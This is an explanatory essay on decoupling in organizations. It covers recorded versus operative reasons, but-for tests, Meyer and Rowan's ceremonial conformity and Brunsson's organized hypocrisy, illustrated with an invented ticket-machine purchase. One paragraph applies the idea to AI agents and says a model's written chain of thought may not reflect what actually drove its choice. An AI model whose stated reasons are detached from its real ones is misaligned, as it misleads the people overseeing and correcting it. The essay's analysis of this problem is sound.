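# When official reasons are detached from real decisions: decoupling in human and AI-staffed organizations

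## What does it mean for an official reason to be detached from a decision?

Organizations explain their decisions in writing. An employer sends a dismissal letter, a company's board records its grounds for a merger, and a public agency publishes a study of a road's likely effects before building it. Courts, shareholders and citizens rely on these documents, but sometimes the reasons in them had little to do with what happened. Organization theorists use the term decoupling for a lasting gap between an organization's formal structure, policies or recorded reasons and what it does or why it does it. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave the classic explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations*: organizations need legitimacy, meaning that outsiders accept them as proper and deserving of support.

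Suppose a city transport office needs new ticket machines, and two firms, Arden and Bexley, bid for the contract. In March the director visits Arden's factory, comes away trusting its engineers, and tells the firm it has won the contract. In April an analyst fills in a scoring sheet with marks for price, reliability and support. Arden gets 86 out of 100 and Bexley gets 79. The office files the sheet with a note that it chose Arden for its higher score.

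That note is the recorded reason, the justification an organization writes down or gives to outsiders for a decision. The director's trust in the engineers is the operative reason, a consideration without which the decision would probably have been different. The note is also a post hoc rationalization, a reason that someone composes after a decision is settled and presents as if it had led to the decision. It would be decoupling if the office bought its buses and software the same way, year after year, while still requiring scoring sheets, but one such file is not enough.

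*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a review of the research, distinguishes this gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends. The second gap would exist if the office scored every bid honestly before buying, but nobody could tell whether the bidders with high scores made better machines.

Some real companies behave much like the invented office. In *Intuition isn't a Substitute for Evidence-based Decision Making* (2009), the business scholar Peter Tingling described a six-month study of financial and engineering companies. Participants said they collected information, analysed it and then chose, but the study observed managers choosing first and ordering analysis to fit the choice. At one financial institution, analysts compared two options for an expensive system upgrade and picked option A. About a year later they repeated the comparison and picked A again.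 Less than six months after that, a new group began a third evaluation. One member learned that the answer ought to be B unless he wanted to take part in a fourth, even if that meant just changing "A" to "B" throughout the earlier documents. Tingling writes that the incident was not isolated but gives no count, so the study is evidence that the practice exists but little evidence of how common it is.

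### The counterfactual test

Dates alone cannot show that a reason is detached. An honest clerk can write down in April why a committee made its decision in March. At the financial institution in Tingling's study, the third evaluation came before the official choice of B, but management had already made up its mind.

Whether an official reason is detached from a decision depends on whether it made a difference. The recorded reason was operative if the decision would probably have changed without it, with everything else the same. Lawyers call this but-for causation. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), a case about employers who fired gay and transgender workers, the U.S. Supreme Court described the test as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

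The philosopher David Lewis based a theory of causation on the same idea in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives his condition for two distinct events that both happened: *e* causally depends on *c* if and only if *e* would not have happened without *c*. Lewis later loosened the condition to allow for chance, so that *e* need only have been much less likely without *c*. The word "probably" in the definition of an operative reason follows the looser version. If a high mark for reliability raised Arden's chance of winning from 30 percent to 90, the mark was operative, even though Arden might have won without it.

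The test of removing a reason to see whether the decision changes has to vary what the deciders believed. Another entry in the same encyclopedia, *Reasons for Action*, uses the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she has been unfaithful. Removing her infidelity changes nothing, since there was none, but without his belief he would not have killed her. A reason can therefore be false and still be the one a person acted on. A recorded reason can also be an excellent justification for a decision without having played any part in it. The entry imagines a government that taxes sugary drinks. Lower child obesity is a good reason for the tax, but some ministers own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, and the shares may be what moved them. Philosophers call lower obesity a normative reason, meaning one that favours the action, and the shares, if they did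 move the ministers, a motivating reason, meaning one on which the agent acted.

A document can also come before a decision without affecting it. Suppose the director let everyone know in January that Arden was the favourite, the analyst scored Arden highest in February, and the office signed the contract in March. To test whether the score mattered, we hold the past fixed and suppose that the director still favoured Arden in January but the score came out low for some other reason. If the office would still have signed, the score and the contract were both effects of the director's preference. Across a hundred such purchases they would agree perfectly, but that agreement would not be evidence that the scores decided anything. It would be a mistake to argue that a low score would have meant the director disliked Arden, that the office would then not have signed, and that the score therefore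 mattered. Lewis ruled out this kind of argument, which he called backtracking.

It is not always possible to change one fact without changing another. Guha Krishnamurthi (2022), in *Not the Standard You're Looking For*, makes this objection to the reasoning in *Bostock*. The Court compared a man attracted to men with a woman attracted to men, and concluded that sex made the difference. But that comparison changes two facts, since the woman is also heterosexual. The Court could also have compared the man with a gay woman, whom the same employer might also have fired. Krishnamurthi and the legal scholar Mitchell Berman propose that when changing one fact forces a change in others, the comparison should hold fixed what is known to have been among the actor's motives, rather than something less likely to have been. The rule is sensible but somewhat awkward for anyone studying an organization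 from outside, because it requires some knowledge of the motives that the test was supposed to reveal. In practice, an investigator has to state which facts they are holding fixed and accept that a different choice might give a different answer.

### When two reasons would each have been enough

Suppose now that Arden was by far the cheaper bidder, and that the office would have bought from the cheaper bidder whatever the director thought. Suppose too that the director trusted Arden enough to choose it at any price. Removing either the low price or the director's trust alone would not have changed the result. By the simple test, neither reason made a difference, which cannot be right, since something caused the decision.

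Philosophers call this overdetermination. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, illustrate it with two children who each throw a rock at a window, when either rock alone would have broken it. According to Bavli (2018), in *Counterfactual Causation*, this puzzle has pushed legal standards of causation into "ambiguity and disarray".

One fix is to remove the two reasons together. If the decision would not have been made with both gone, but would have been made with either one alone, then the pair was operative and each reason was sufficient. The second condition is needed because otherwise any irrelevant detail, such as the colour of Arden's brochure, could pass as a cause by being removed alongside a real one.

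In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins*, an accounting firm had denied partnership to a woman. The Supreme Court held that to escape liability, the firm had to show that its legitimate reason, "standing alone", would have led it to the same decision. Showing that it had such a reason was not enough. This standard is demanding but useful for any recorded reason, because almost any organization can find a respectable consideration that was present at the time.

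A related difficulty is preemption. In Lewis's example, two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first fires, and the second, who would otherwise have killed him, sees this and holds back. Lewis distinguished the two by tracing the chain of events, which runs unbroken from the first assassin through the bullet to the death, while no such chain leads from the second. Similarly, if the director promised Arden the contract before anyone opened the price quotations, price did not produce the decision, even though it would have been enough to do so. In such cases, messages and drafts are better evidence than hypothetical reasoning about what the office would have done.

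### Four relations between record and decision

We can use the test to sort recorded reasons by their effect on the decision. The table shows variations of the ticket-machine case, and in each one the recorded reason is Arden's higher score.

| Relation | What happened | What happens if Arden's bid deserves a lower score than Bexley's |
|---|---|---|
| The reason produced the decision | The office scored both bids in February and bought from the higher scorer | The office buys from Bexley |
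| The reason was one of several causes | The director weighed the scores together with the factory visit, and neither would have been enough alone | The office probably buys from Bexley |
| The reason only ratified the decision | The director chose in March, and an honest scoring in April happened to favour Arden | The office buys from Arden and leaves the sheet out of the file |
| The reason hides a different cause | The director chose Arden because a relative works there, and the analyst adjusted the marks until Arden led | The analyst adjusts the marks further |

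Most real decisions probably belong in the second row. In *Bostock*, the Supreme Court used a car accident to show that an event can have more than one but-for cause. One driver ran a red light, the other failed to signal a turn, and the collision would not have happened without both failures. A record that mentions only one of several causes is incomplete, which is a smaller fault than being detached, but it can still mislead if it omits the more important cause.

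The second and third rows differ in whether the later check could have stopped the decision from going ahead. If a score of 40 in April would have led the office to cancel, the scoring was a real safeguard and the score counts among the causes, even though it came later. Tingling accepts that analysis after a decision can be extremely important for validating a choice. Such analysis becomes a problem when no result would have changed the decision.

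Tingling and Brydon (2010), in *Is Decision-Based Evidence Making Necessarily Bad?*, draw a similar distinction between evidence used to make, inform or support a decision. These uses correspond roughly to the first three rows. Their scheme has no separate term for concealment, but one of their cases suggests how it can happen even when the real reason isn't scandalous. A major North American financial institution, quite possibly the one in Tingling's earlier article, was considering a new e-mail platform. Two reviews had recommended staying with the existing supplier. The head of a small, profitable and influential division wanted to switch because the new platform would work better with a specialized tool that only that division used. Someone could have written that reason down and defended it. If it did settle the matter, then a report that ranked the new platform first on general merit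 would have concealed a respectable reason by giving a more impressive one.

### Detachment without deceit

Most detached reasons are not lies. A lie requires someone who knows that a statement is false and wants others to believe it, while a reason is detached if it simply made no difference to the decision. The analyst who fills in the April sheet may never have heard of the factory visit, and may believe that the scores will decide the matter.

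The people making the decision can be sincere too. *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions*, in Scientific American, reports experiments in which Carlson and Russo gave 126 students the papers of a mock civil case and 122 others those of a mock criminal case. All of them first watched a video, made for jurors in Wisconsin, that warned against hasty conclusions, but their tentative leanings still affected how they read new evidence. Students judging a mock case differ from officials awarding a contract, but the mechanism carries over easily. A director who left the factory already inclined towards Arden would read an ambiguous reliability report as favourable, and would then remember the report as a reason for the choice.

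Subordinates can shape the evidence for a decision without being told to. At the financial institution Tingling studied, one analyst thought of a creative alternative to both options but didn't mention it because she felt management did not want to hear it. Every sentence in the resulting evaluation could have been true even though it left out her idea. Tingling and Brydon found that subordinates shape evidence to fit what they think their leaders expect, and that many managers don't realize their own subordinates are doing this.

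Some theorists go further and argue that organizations ordinarily justify their actions after the fact. Starbuck (1983), in *Organizations as Action Generators*, argued that organizations mostly act without reflection and then create problems, threats and opportunities to justify what they did. Martha Feldman and James March, in a paper discussed in *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012) on the management blog Eight to Late, observed that organizations ask for reports they do not read and "act first and receive requested information later". On their account, people gather information partly because having it is a sign of competence. These claims describe a general tendency. Read strongly, they would leave the first row of the table nearly empty, but whether that is so has to be settled case by case.

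An official reason can also involve deceit without being detached from the decision. Suppose an employee forges a quotation to make Arden look cheap, and the director believes it and chooses Arden for its price. The recorded reason is false, but it did produce the decision. Courts use the word "pretext" only for cases that combine deceit and detachment, where a stated reason conceals the real one.

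### Why the difference matters to principals

A principal is the person or body that an organization or agent is supposed to act for. For the transport office, this might be the city council, whose members did not visit the factory and have only the file. If they only want to know whether Arden's machines were a sound purchase, a detached reason may be enough, since the prices and reliability figures can be accurate regardless of who looked at them or when. But councils also want to judge the people who made the choice, and the file wrongly credits the director with a comparison.

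Detached reasons make decisions harder to correct. Suppose the machines break down and the council orders the office to double the weight it gives to reliability. The next director picks a favourite, the next analyst applies the new weights, and the purchase is the same as it would have been under the old ones, because the weights do not determine the choice. Decisions also become harder to predict. Bexley reads the published scores, cuts its price by a tenth, and loses again.

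Tingling adds that, over time, managers may come to believe their own documents, while the staff who wrote them grow cynical and stop offering ideas.

The same questions now arise about AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a language model, that pursue a task by taking a series of actions, such as searching files, sending messages or placing orders. Many language models write out a chain of thought, which is the text they produce while working towards an answer. An AI-staffed organization is a firm, agency or unit in which AI agents make or prepare most decisions on behalf of human principals. If the ticket-machine office were one, the council would have the agent's chain of thought from March as well as the scoring sheet from April. Both are written reasons. Like the February scores, a chain of thought written before the choice may have produced it, or the text and the choice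 may both have followed from something the text leaves out. Researchers use the word faithfulness for the degree to which a model's written reasons match what drove its output.

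## Why would an organization keep procedures that do not govern its work?

If the transport office bought everything the way it bought its ticket machines, it would fill in scoring sheets that never changed a purchase. It would still have to pay the analyst, train new staff in the scoring method and store the files. An office that cared only about getting good machines cheaply would either drop the sheets or use them to choose what to buy.

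The prevailing theory of organizations in the 1970s had trouble explaining an office like this. It drew on Max Weber, the German sociologist who studied the rise of bureaucracy. It held that as markets and states grew more complex, work needed more coordination, and organizations with written rules and clear lines of authority spread because they coordinated it best. That assumes people follow the rules, but Meyer and Rowan pointed out that researchers kept finding that staff often broke them, managers left decisions unimplemented, and inspections were too vague to coordinate much. They wanted to explain why modern societies have so much formal structure without assuming that it governs the work. By formal structure they meant an organization's blueprint, including its departments, positions and programmes and the goals and policies that link them.

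### Adopting rules for the acceptance they bring

Their explanation starts outside the organization, with the beliefs people in modern societies share about how a proper organization does things. People expect a proper company to have a personnel department, for example, and a proper public office to compare bids. Meyer and Rowan called such beliefs rationalized myths. They are rationalized because they treat a social purpose as a technical problem and prescribe an impersonal procedure for solving it. They are myths because people take the procedure for granted, whatever its effect on the work. A rationalized myth can be true. Scoring bids may well lead to better purchases, but the council would expect scoring sheets even if nobody had studied whether they help.

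Some of these myths begin as a practice that worked well in one place, and people then write it up as a general principle and apply it elsewhere. Legislatures and courts create others by making a procedure compulsory. Organizations also promote their own. School administrators who design a new curriculum try to get it recognized as good educational theory or as a government requirement, and car makers try to influence the legal standards for an adequate car.

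Once a myth is established, organizations can adopt it almost ready-made. In Meyer and Rowan's example, psychology produced a theory of how to select employees and certified specialists to apply it, and personnel departments then appeared in all sorts of organizations. An organization that leaves out an expected part looks negligent. A large employer with no arrangements for its workers' medical care, for example, may pay more for insurance and face greater legal liability. A No Smoking sign protects its owner from a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces it.

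Legitimacy also brings money and cooperation, because investors, funders and job applicants are more willing to deal with an organization that follows recognized procedures. Meyer and Rowan argue in their Proposition 3 that organizations that build socially accepted procedures into their formal structure gain legitimacy, obtain more resources and become more likely to survive. This effect is separate from that of efficiency, so an organization can survive by doing its work well, by appearing legitimate, or by some of both. They give American school districts as an example of survival through acceptance. Schooling is compulsory, districts have a near monopoly on it, and families and governments keep using and funding schools almost automatically, whether or not the pupils learn much. A large defence contractor may likewise get paid for following the agreed procedures even if its product doesn't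 work.

This explains why the transport office keeps its sheets. The sheets don't improve the quality of its machines, but they help persuade the council to renew the office's budget, and the office can show them to a losing bidder who complains. Ceremonial conformity means following a procedure for the acceptance it brings, whether or not it affects the work.

### Conflicts between the rules and the work

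Ceremonial conformity causes trouble when the accepted rules don't suit the work and following them costs money. A bus company has to run its required routes even when there are few passengers. A university that hires a Nobel Prize winner may attract grants and better students, but it gets less teaching for its money. General rules may also not fit particular cases. A compulsory curriculum may not suit the children in a given classroom, and a conventional treatment may make little sense for a given patient.

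The rules can also conflict with each other, since they come from different parts of society. Meyer and Rowan observe that every level of government, and individual teachers too, may claim to decide what a school teaches. A school that wants everyone's support has to build all these claims into its structure, even though it could not act on all of them at once.

Meyer and Rowan consider four alternatives and think each fails. An organization could resist the ceremonial requirements and present itself as efficient. But it may not be able to document its efficiency, and it would lose the resources and stability that conformity brings. It could instead conform rigidly and cut back its dealings with outsiders to keep them from disturbing the rules. It could then no longer manage ordinary exchanges with suppliers or clients, and its staff and supporters would soon lose patience, because an organization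 also has to look as though its procedures work.

Alternatively, it could admit that its rules do not fit its work, but this would undermine the beliefs that led outsiders to support it. Or it could promise reform, but this would concede that its present structure is not valid. This last objection seems the weakest of the four, since an organization might survive on promises of reform for a long time. The Swedish organization theorist Nils Brunsson later made this kind of gap between talk and action central to his account of organized hypocrisy.

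### Keeping the gap open

Meyer and Rowan think the stable solution is to keep the rules and the work separate. In their Proposition 4, they state that attempts to control and coordinate work in such organizations create conflicts and make them lose legitimacy, so the parts of the formal structure become decoupled from the work and from one another. Managers who insisted that the work closely match the rules would only produce what they call "a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". If managers don't insist on this, the school can keep its official curriculum while each teacher adapts lessons to the class.

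Delegating to professionals is one of several ordinary practices that help keep an organization's procedures separate from its work. A head teacher who leaves the lesson to a certified teacher, or a hospital manager who leaves the treatment to a doctor, has a respectable reason not to watch what happens, because the professional's certificate takes the place of supervision.

Organizations also keep their goals vague or define them by category, which makes the goals hard to fail at. As Meyer and Rowan put it, hospitals treat patients rather than cure them, and schools produce students rather than learning. A hospital has treated a patient once a doctor has followed an accepted procedure, even if the patient gets no better. Meyer and Rowan also wrote that hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates and that schools play down measures of achievement. They gave no figures for either claim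 and presented both as well-known features of organizations.

Inspection continues, but in a ceremonial form. Labaree (2023), in *Educational Organizations as Loosely-Coupled Systems*, quotes Meyer and Rowan's rule defining education as a certified teacher teaching a standardized topic to a registered student in an accredited school. An inspector can verify every part of that definition from the files without finding out whether anyone learned anything. The equivalent for the transport office would be an auditor who checks that each purchase has a completed scoring sheet but never compares the date on the sheet with the date on the contract.

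Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, trustees and governments often help sustain these procedures by accepting credentials and broad categories at face value, partly because this keeps relationships more stable than constant checking would. Real evaluation is disruptive because it implies that someone may be incompetent or dishonest. Meyer and Rowan noticed that the American federal government was keen to evaluate social programmes run by state, local and private bodies, but usually did not evaluate those it fully controlled. They took this as a sign that evaluation was partly a way of undermining rivals.

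Work can still be orderly when official procedures do not govern it, because people sort out practical problems informally, often in ways the rules do not allow. Such an organization therefore puts a high value on getting along with colleagues.

### The logic of confidence and good faith

Decoupling would not last if people kept asking whether the rules were working. Meyer and Rowan think a second device protects it, the "logic of confidence and good faith", in which people inside and outside the organization assume that things are as they seem and that everyone is doing their job properly.

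They compare this with the way people protect each other's dignity in conversation. In *Interaction Ritual*, Goffman (1982), a collection that first appeared in 1967, described how people present a certain image of themselves and how others usually let it stand. He called this a "working" acceptance rather than a "real" one, because people go along with claims that they do not privately believe. Meyer and Rowan borrow three of the practices he described:

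- Avoidance means staying away from encounters that might expose someone. People send a go-between to handle a delicate matter, for instance.
- Discretion means leaving unsaid the facts that would contradict what another person has claimed.
- Overlooking means acting as if an embarrassing event did not happen, or as if it did happen but was not embarrassing. Goffman mentions parade grounds where etiquette may require the marchers to treat a person who faints as if they were not there.

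All three could happen in the transport office. The finance department stays away from meetings with suppliers. The analyst has heard about the factory visit but doesn't mention it. When an auditor notices that a sheet is dated three weeks after the contract, everyone agrees that the office was busy that month and somebody fell behind with the filing.

Writers on the theory differ over how deliberate this is. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017), a review of the research, describes decoupling as originally a conscious disconnect between structure and practice, and adds that organizations that decouple must avoid close inspection or be exposed as frauds. Meyer and Rowan themselves describe it more mildly, writing that the confidence ceremony produces is "in no way fraudulent", because it commits people to making things work behind the scenes. For example, a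 teacher who believes in the official curriculum may put more effort into helping the pupils it does not suit.

Both descriptions probably fit some organizations. An investigator might find a memo or a witness if the disconnect was conscious, but if people were sincere, there might be nobody who could describe it. In either case, Boxenbaum and Jonsson's corollary applies that an organization whose structure is decoupled from its work will try to avoid scrutiny, or at least to control how it happens. Limits on who may inspect the work, and on what they may look at, are therefore some evidence of decoupling, although an organization may also need them to protect trade secrets or patients' privacy.

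Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organizations are good for society overall. They thought decoupling protects some ineffective work, but that commitment to wider social purposes may sometimes achieve more in the long run than efficiency in daily tasks.

### Where decoupling should occur

Under this theory, organizations can decouple to different degrees. Meyer and Rowan place them on a continuum according to what their survival depends on. At one end are organizations that use well-understood methods to make things buyers can easily judge. At the other end are organizations whose methods are uncertain, whose results are hard to judge, and whose survival depends on conforming to accepted rules. Schools, research units and government bureaucracies are closer to this end.

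Decoupling should be most common where outsiders demand proper procedure but cannot easily judge the result. Customers and governments can inspect each car, and a defective one can lead to legal action against its maker. A car maker whose official production methods had nothing to do with what happened on the assembly line would therefore risk making bad cars and losing customers. It is much harder to prove that a student leaving school is poorly educated, or that the school is to blame, so a school might receive no complaints even if its lessons had nothing to do with its official teaching methods.

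Both conditions matter. A street musician's work may be hard to evaluate, but nobody asks to see the musician's policies, so there is little formal structure to decouple. Accepted rules and measurable results can also occur together. An electricity company must follow many regulations, but its customers notice immediately if the power goes off. The single continuum does not handle such cases very well because it puts dependence on rules and dependence on results at opposite ends. Meyer and Rowan do say, however, that every organization faces both demands to some degree.

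An organization's place on the continuum can change. Meyer and Rowan argue that how easily a result can be judged depends partly on how people define it. They say American schools once provided fairly specific training and had to meet strict standards of efficiency, but came to provide a vaguer service that people judged by certificates. The reverse could also happen. If a government began to test every pupil each year and fund schools by the scores, the theory would predict less decoupling, at least in the tested subjects.

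### Why organizations adopt the same procedures

Meyer and Rowan explain why an organization would want to look proper, but they say less about how so many organizations come to look proper in the same way. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell addressed this in an influential 1983 article, *The Iron Cage Revisited*. They identified three pressures behind isomorphism, the tendency of organizations in the same field to become alike. Boxenbaum and Jonsson summarize these pressures.

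Coercive pressure comes from bodies that have power over the organization. A state may require a procedure by law, or a funder may refuse grants to anyone who does not use its accounting methods. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, since managers who do not know what works copy organizations that seem successful. Normative pressure comes from shared ideas of what is right, often those of professions whose members learn similar standards in training and take them from one employer to the next. The transport office might use scoring sheets because the city's purchasing rules require them, because a larger city uses them, or because its analysts were taught that a responsible buyer scores bids.

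*Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) describes a case that the two sociologists observed firsthand. WNET, a public television station in New York, relied on government money, and the Reagan administration's cuts pressured it not to upset its critics in Washington. The station was also open to the kind of imitation that spreads in uncertain times. It brought in consultants, who recommended replacing its many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, partly to make the station seem modern. Harrison says it came to look like any other broadcaster.

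The case illustrates the pressures well, but it is not clearly a case of decoupling, because the new structure may have changed how WNET made programmes. If so, the station conformed in substance as well as appearance. Boxenbaum and Jonsson note that researchers have paid surprisingly little attention to how isomorphism and decoupling relate, but one finding they review connects the two. In a 1987 study of American schools, John Meyer, Scott and Strang found more similarity at the higher levels of administration than at the lower levels, which are closer to the teaching. We would expect this if the accepted rules shaped administration more than teaching.

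In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture that shares its title with the article, Powell (2023) says that when competition is fierce and only the best performers survive, competition alone makes organizations in the same niche alike. The three pressures matter when competition is weaker and the organizations belong to a well-structured field. Mimetic pressure arises when success is ambiguous or hard to predict, which is close to Meyer and Rowan's condition for decoupling. Powell says he and DiMaggio would now criticize their article, among other things, because coercive pressure sounds much like the older idea that organizations do what the holders of their resources want, and because the article did not settle what happens when the pressures conflict.

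### From structures to single decisions

The discussion so far concerns formal structure (departments, policies and standing procedures). A recorded reason belongs to one decision, so the theory does not automatically apply to it. If a school neglects its official curriculum, for example, we still do not know why it expelled a particular pupil.

Meyer and Rowan describe accepted structure as an account, an explanation that protects the organization from having its conduct questioned. They compare the language of organizations with the words people use to explain each other's behaviour, such as jealousy or love. To make sense of an organization's act, we say that its engineers or accountants dealt with the matter, often without knowing who they are or what they did.

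Their closest example to a recorded reason is an econometric analysis, a statistical study of economic data that a company might attach to its plans. They write that such analyses help win over investors and customers "though no one may read, understand, or believe them". If the plan fails, the managers can use the analysis to show that they decided rationally. The company's team of economists is part of its formal structure, but the analysis they write for a plan is a reason for a particular decision.

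We need three further assumptions to extend this argument to recorded reasons in general. First, outsiders expect certain kinds of reasons, such as figures or expert opinions. Second, the considerations that actually move the people in charge are different, or at least harder to defend. Third, outsiders judge the decision largely by its file, without checking whether the stated reason affected it. When all three hold, an organization can gain legitimacy from a reason just as it does from a department, so it has a motive to supply one whatever the decision was based on.

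A desire for legitimacy can explain why an organization produces a document, but we still need the counterfactual test to find out whether the document influenced a decision. A company may commission an analysis to impress investors and then change its plans because of the findings. An organization's usual practice doesn't settle an individual case either. The transport office might ignore nine scoring sheets out of ten and follow the tenth because the director had no favourite that time.

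The extension also changes where we should expect a gap. Ticket machines are easy to judge because passengers notice when they break. But the council cannot easily judge the choice of Arden over Bexley, because nobody will see how Bexley's machines would have performed in the same stations. Many decisions are hard to judge for this reason, even in organizations whose products are easy to judge. For example, a car maker may be able to hide why it closed one factory rather than another, even though its customers would notice a bad car.

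Stated reasons are easier to test than structures in one respect, because they make specific claims about individual cases. A personnel department can make thousands of hiring decisions look proper without anyone mentioning a particular applicant. But if someone writes that the company rejected an applicant for lack of experience, an investigator can look for an equally inexperienced person whom the company hired.

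## How can saying one thing and doing another keep an organization going?

In Meyer and Rowan's account, outsiders mainly want an organization to look proper, and it decouples because what looks proper does not always suit the work. Brunsson's 1986 article *Organizing for Inconsistencies* concentrates on a harder problem, that outsiders often want incompatible things. For example, people expect a company to make high profits, provide many jobs and cause little pollution. A company can sometimes avoid this conflict by moving into a market where everyone wants much the same thing, but a town's government has to deal with everyone who lives there.

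Brunsson argued that an organization can satisfy people with three kinds of output. Its products are the goods, services or buildings it provides. Its talk includes speeches, interviews, policy statements and annual reports. Its decisions, when it publishes them in minutes or budgets, also show outsiders what it stands for. Contradictory products are awkward and expensive to make, but contradictory talk and decisions are easy to produce as long as nobody has to carry them out. An organization can therefore practice organized hypocrisy, talking in line with one group's wishes, deciding in line with another's and producing in line with a third's.

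Suppose the city council wants the transport office to support local manufacturers, while passengers want low fares. The office could announce that it favours local firms, vote to reserve part of next year's budget for them, and buy cheap imported machines this year.

### The school and the Town Hall

Brunsson based the theory on studies of Swedish municipalities, including eight years of events in a town he calls Runtown. Its voters wanted several large investments, but it could afford only one. In an election year, the leading politicians drew up a priority list of 44 projects with a new school at the top, and during the campaign they said they would build the school as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, the same politicians made a new list. The school was now next to last, and a project they had formally decided on before the election was last.

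A month later they adopted a budget that included neither. It contained two projects from the top of the new list and two from the bottom. Over the next year the town carried out only one of the four, a new Town Hall.

Supporters of the school therefore got first place on a list and a campaign promise. Supporters of the last-placed project got a formal decision, and three other projects were included in the budget. The case clearly shows that talk, decisions and products can become inconsistent with one another within a short time. It is weaker evidence that this inconsistency maintained support for the town's government, because Brunsson does not report how voters reacted or whether the Town Hall would have met more resistance without the earlier promises.

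### How a promise can help the opposite action

Brunsson came to argue that promising an action often makes it less likely. *Timely Hypocrisy?* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2020) quotes his later claim that talk and decisions in one direction "compensate for actions in the opposite direction". In one of his examples, an organization sets up a council for gender equality. People who were pressing for equality see that someone is dealing with it and press less hard, so managers can postpone or drop changes to pay or promotion. *Forms of Talk-Action-Inconsistency* (2017) calls this pattern reverse coupling.

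Compensation might also explain why governments sometimes carry out their opponents' policies. Brunsson observes that a liberal government came to power in the late 1970s, after 44 years of socialist rule, and nationalized more of Swedish industry than any other government. He suggests that a government known for speaking against a policy may be able to carry it out with less risk of losing support.

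This is a stronger claim than decoupling. If the office's policy on local firms were merely decoupled from its purchases, deleting the policy would change nothing. If the policy compensates for the purchases, deleting it might bring protests from local manufacturers and stop the office from buying imported machines. The policy would have affected the purchase, although nobody counted it as a reason to buy from abroad. So an investigator who finds that a decision would have been different without some official statement still needs to ask whether the statement influenced the people deciding or only calmed the people who might have objected.

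### Action organizations and political organizations

Lipson (2002), in *Peacekeeping*, summarizes two contrasting ideal types of organization from Brunsson's 1989 book, *The Organization of Hypocrisy*. An action organization, such as a factory, gets its resources by making something efficiently. Its talk and decisions have to match the work because they coordinate it. A political organization, such as a parliament, gets support by reflecting the conflicting demands of the people it represents, and hypocrisy is normal there.

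The two types need different people and habits. According to Brunsson, action organizations recruit people who share their goals, and settle disagreements through the hierarchy. Political organizations recruit people because they disagree, and let them argue in public. Political organizations also prefer problems to solutions, since it is hard to find a solution that suits everyone but easy to discuss a problem in a way that leaves room for all sides. Problems that nobody can solve are especially attractive, and Brunsson's examples are drug abuse, crime, death and truth.

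Most real organizations have to do both jobs. Runtown's government had to voice the town's disagreements and also run the town. Brunsson thinks this dilemma has no solution, but that organizations can cope by keeping politics and action apart:

- They can alternate. In the 1970s Runtown went through periods of open conflict, when it did almost nothing, and periods of compromise, when it built things.
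- They can divide up the issues, arguing in public about taxes and welfare payments while seeking agreement on city planning.
- They can treat audiences differently. Swedish local governments negotiated with companies in closed committees but displayed their divisions to voters before elections.
- They can give the jobs to different units. Some Runtown politicians voted for measures in the town's executive and then against the same measures in the council, because they thought council votes were for showing disagreement.

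When politicians and administrators are separate, a formal decision can connect them in two ways. In implementation, politicians decide first and administrators are supposed to carry out the decision. In legitimation, administrators start with something they have done or want to do, then persuade politicians to adopt a decision describing it. Legitimation gets more done because the people who have to act are already convinced. Brunsson therefore expects legitimation for complicated projects, and implementation for simple matters such as paying out money, or for actions that nobody much wants. If he is right, administrators will often have settled the decisions with the largest practical consequences before the recorded deliberation begins.

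### Why careful analysis can get in the way

Brunsson thinks the decision-making procedure that textbooks recommend is a poor way to get an organization to act. Textbooks advise stating the goals, listing several alternatives and weighing the good and bad consequences of each. Stating the goals shows people that they disagree about them, and listing the drawbacks of every option makes them doubt that any will work. He calls such procedures "depressive" because people who go through them become pessimistic about their power to change anything. An organization that needs its members' commitment does better to consider one or two alternatives, dwell on the benefits, and adjust its goals to fit the option it favours.

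In *Radical Institutionalism and Public Administration*, a review of Brunsson's books, Skelley (2000) quotes Brunsson's advice to managers that "decision irrationality and ideological narrow-mindedness may be functionally effective".

Rational procedures can also take the place of action. Budgeting is Brunsson's main example. Each department argues for its projects, and every interest gets a hearing, yet the studies he cites found that the process had little influence on where the money went. An organization that cannot meet the demands on it can instead hold a thorough inquiry that all sides can take part in.

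This makes a file harder to interpret. If the transport office spends a year comparing six suppliers on twenty criteria, it may be choosing carefully, or it may have no money for ticket machines and need to look busy. The director who came back enthusiastic from Arden's factory had a one-sided view of the bids, but in Brunsson's terms that was a good basis for getting the machines installed. Brunsson's claim seems most convincing where people disagree about goals, since engineers who all want a bridge to stand up can compare six designs without quarrelling and then build one.

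### Information that nobody uses

Feldman and March's 1981 paper *Information in Organizations as Symbol and Signal* explains unused analysis without requiring any conflict between outsiders. If people used information only to make choices, they would gather it before choosing, use whatever was relevant, and look at what they had before asking for more. According to Eight to Late's summary of the paper, organizations regularly do none of these things, and they also collect information unrelated to any decision.

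Organizations gather more information than they use partly because people can absorb only so much and some information turns out to be irrelevant. But Feldman and March also pointed to incentives. The people who gather information are often not the people who use it, so they may supply a great deal without much regard for whether it helps. Decision-makers know that many of their choices will look wrong later, so they ask for more information than they can use in order to be able to show that they considered whatever went wrong.

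Organizations also collect information to watch for problems, as when employees log their hours, and most of it matters only if something needs correcting. People who want a particular outcome supply slanted information to persuade the decision-maker, their rivals respond with more, and the decision-maker sensibly distrusts all of it.

Above all, gathering information signals competence. People often cannot tell whether a decision was good, so they judge managers by how much evidence they gathered. This gives managers a reason to order reports even if they do not intend to read them.

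Whether an unread record is ceremonial depends on why the organization keeps it. A report ordered for show is ceremonial, but a log of working hours may affect how employees behave because they know someone could check it. Counting unread documents therefore overstates how much of an organization's paperwork is for appearance.

### Is the hypocrisy deliberate?

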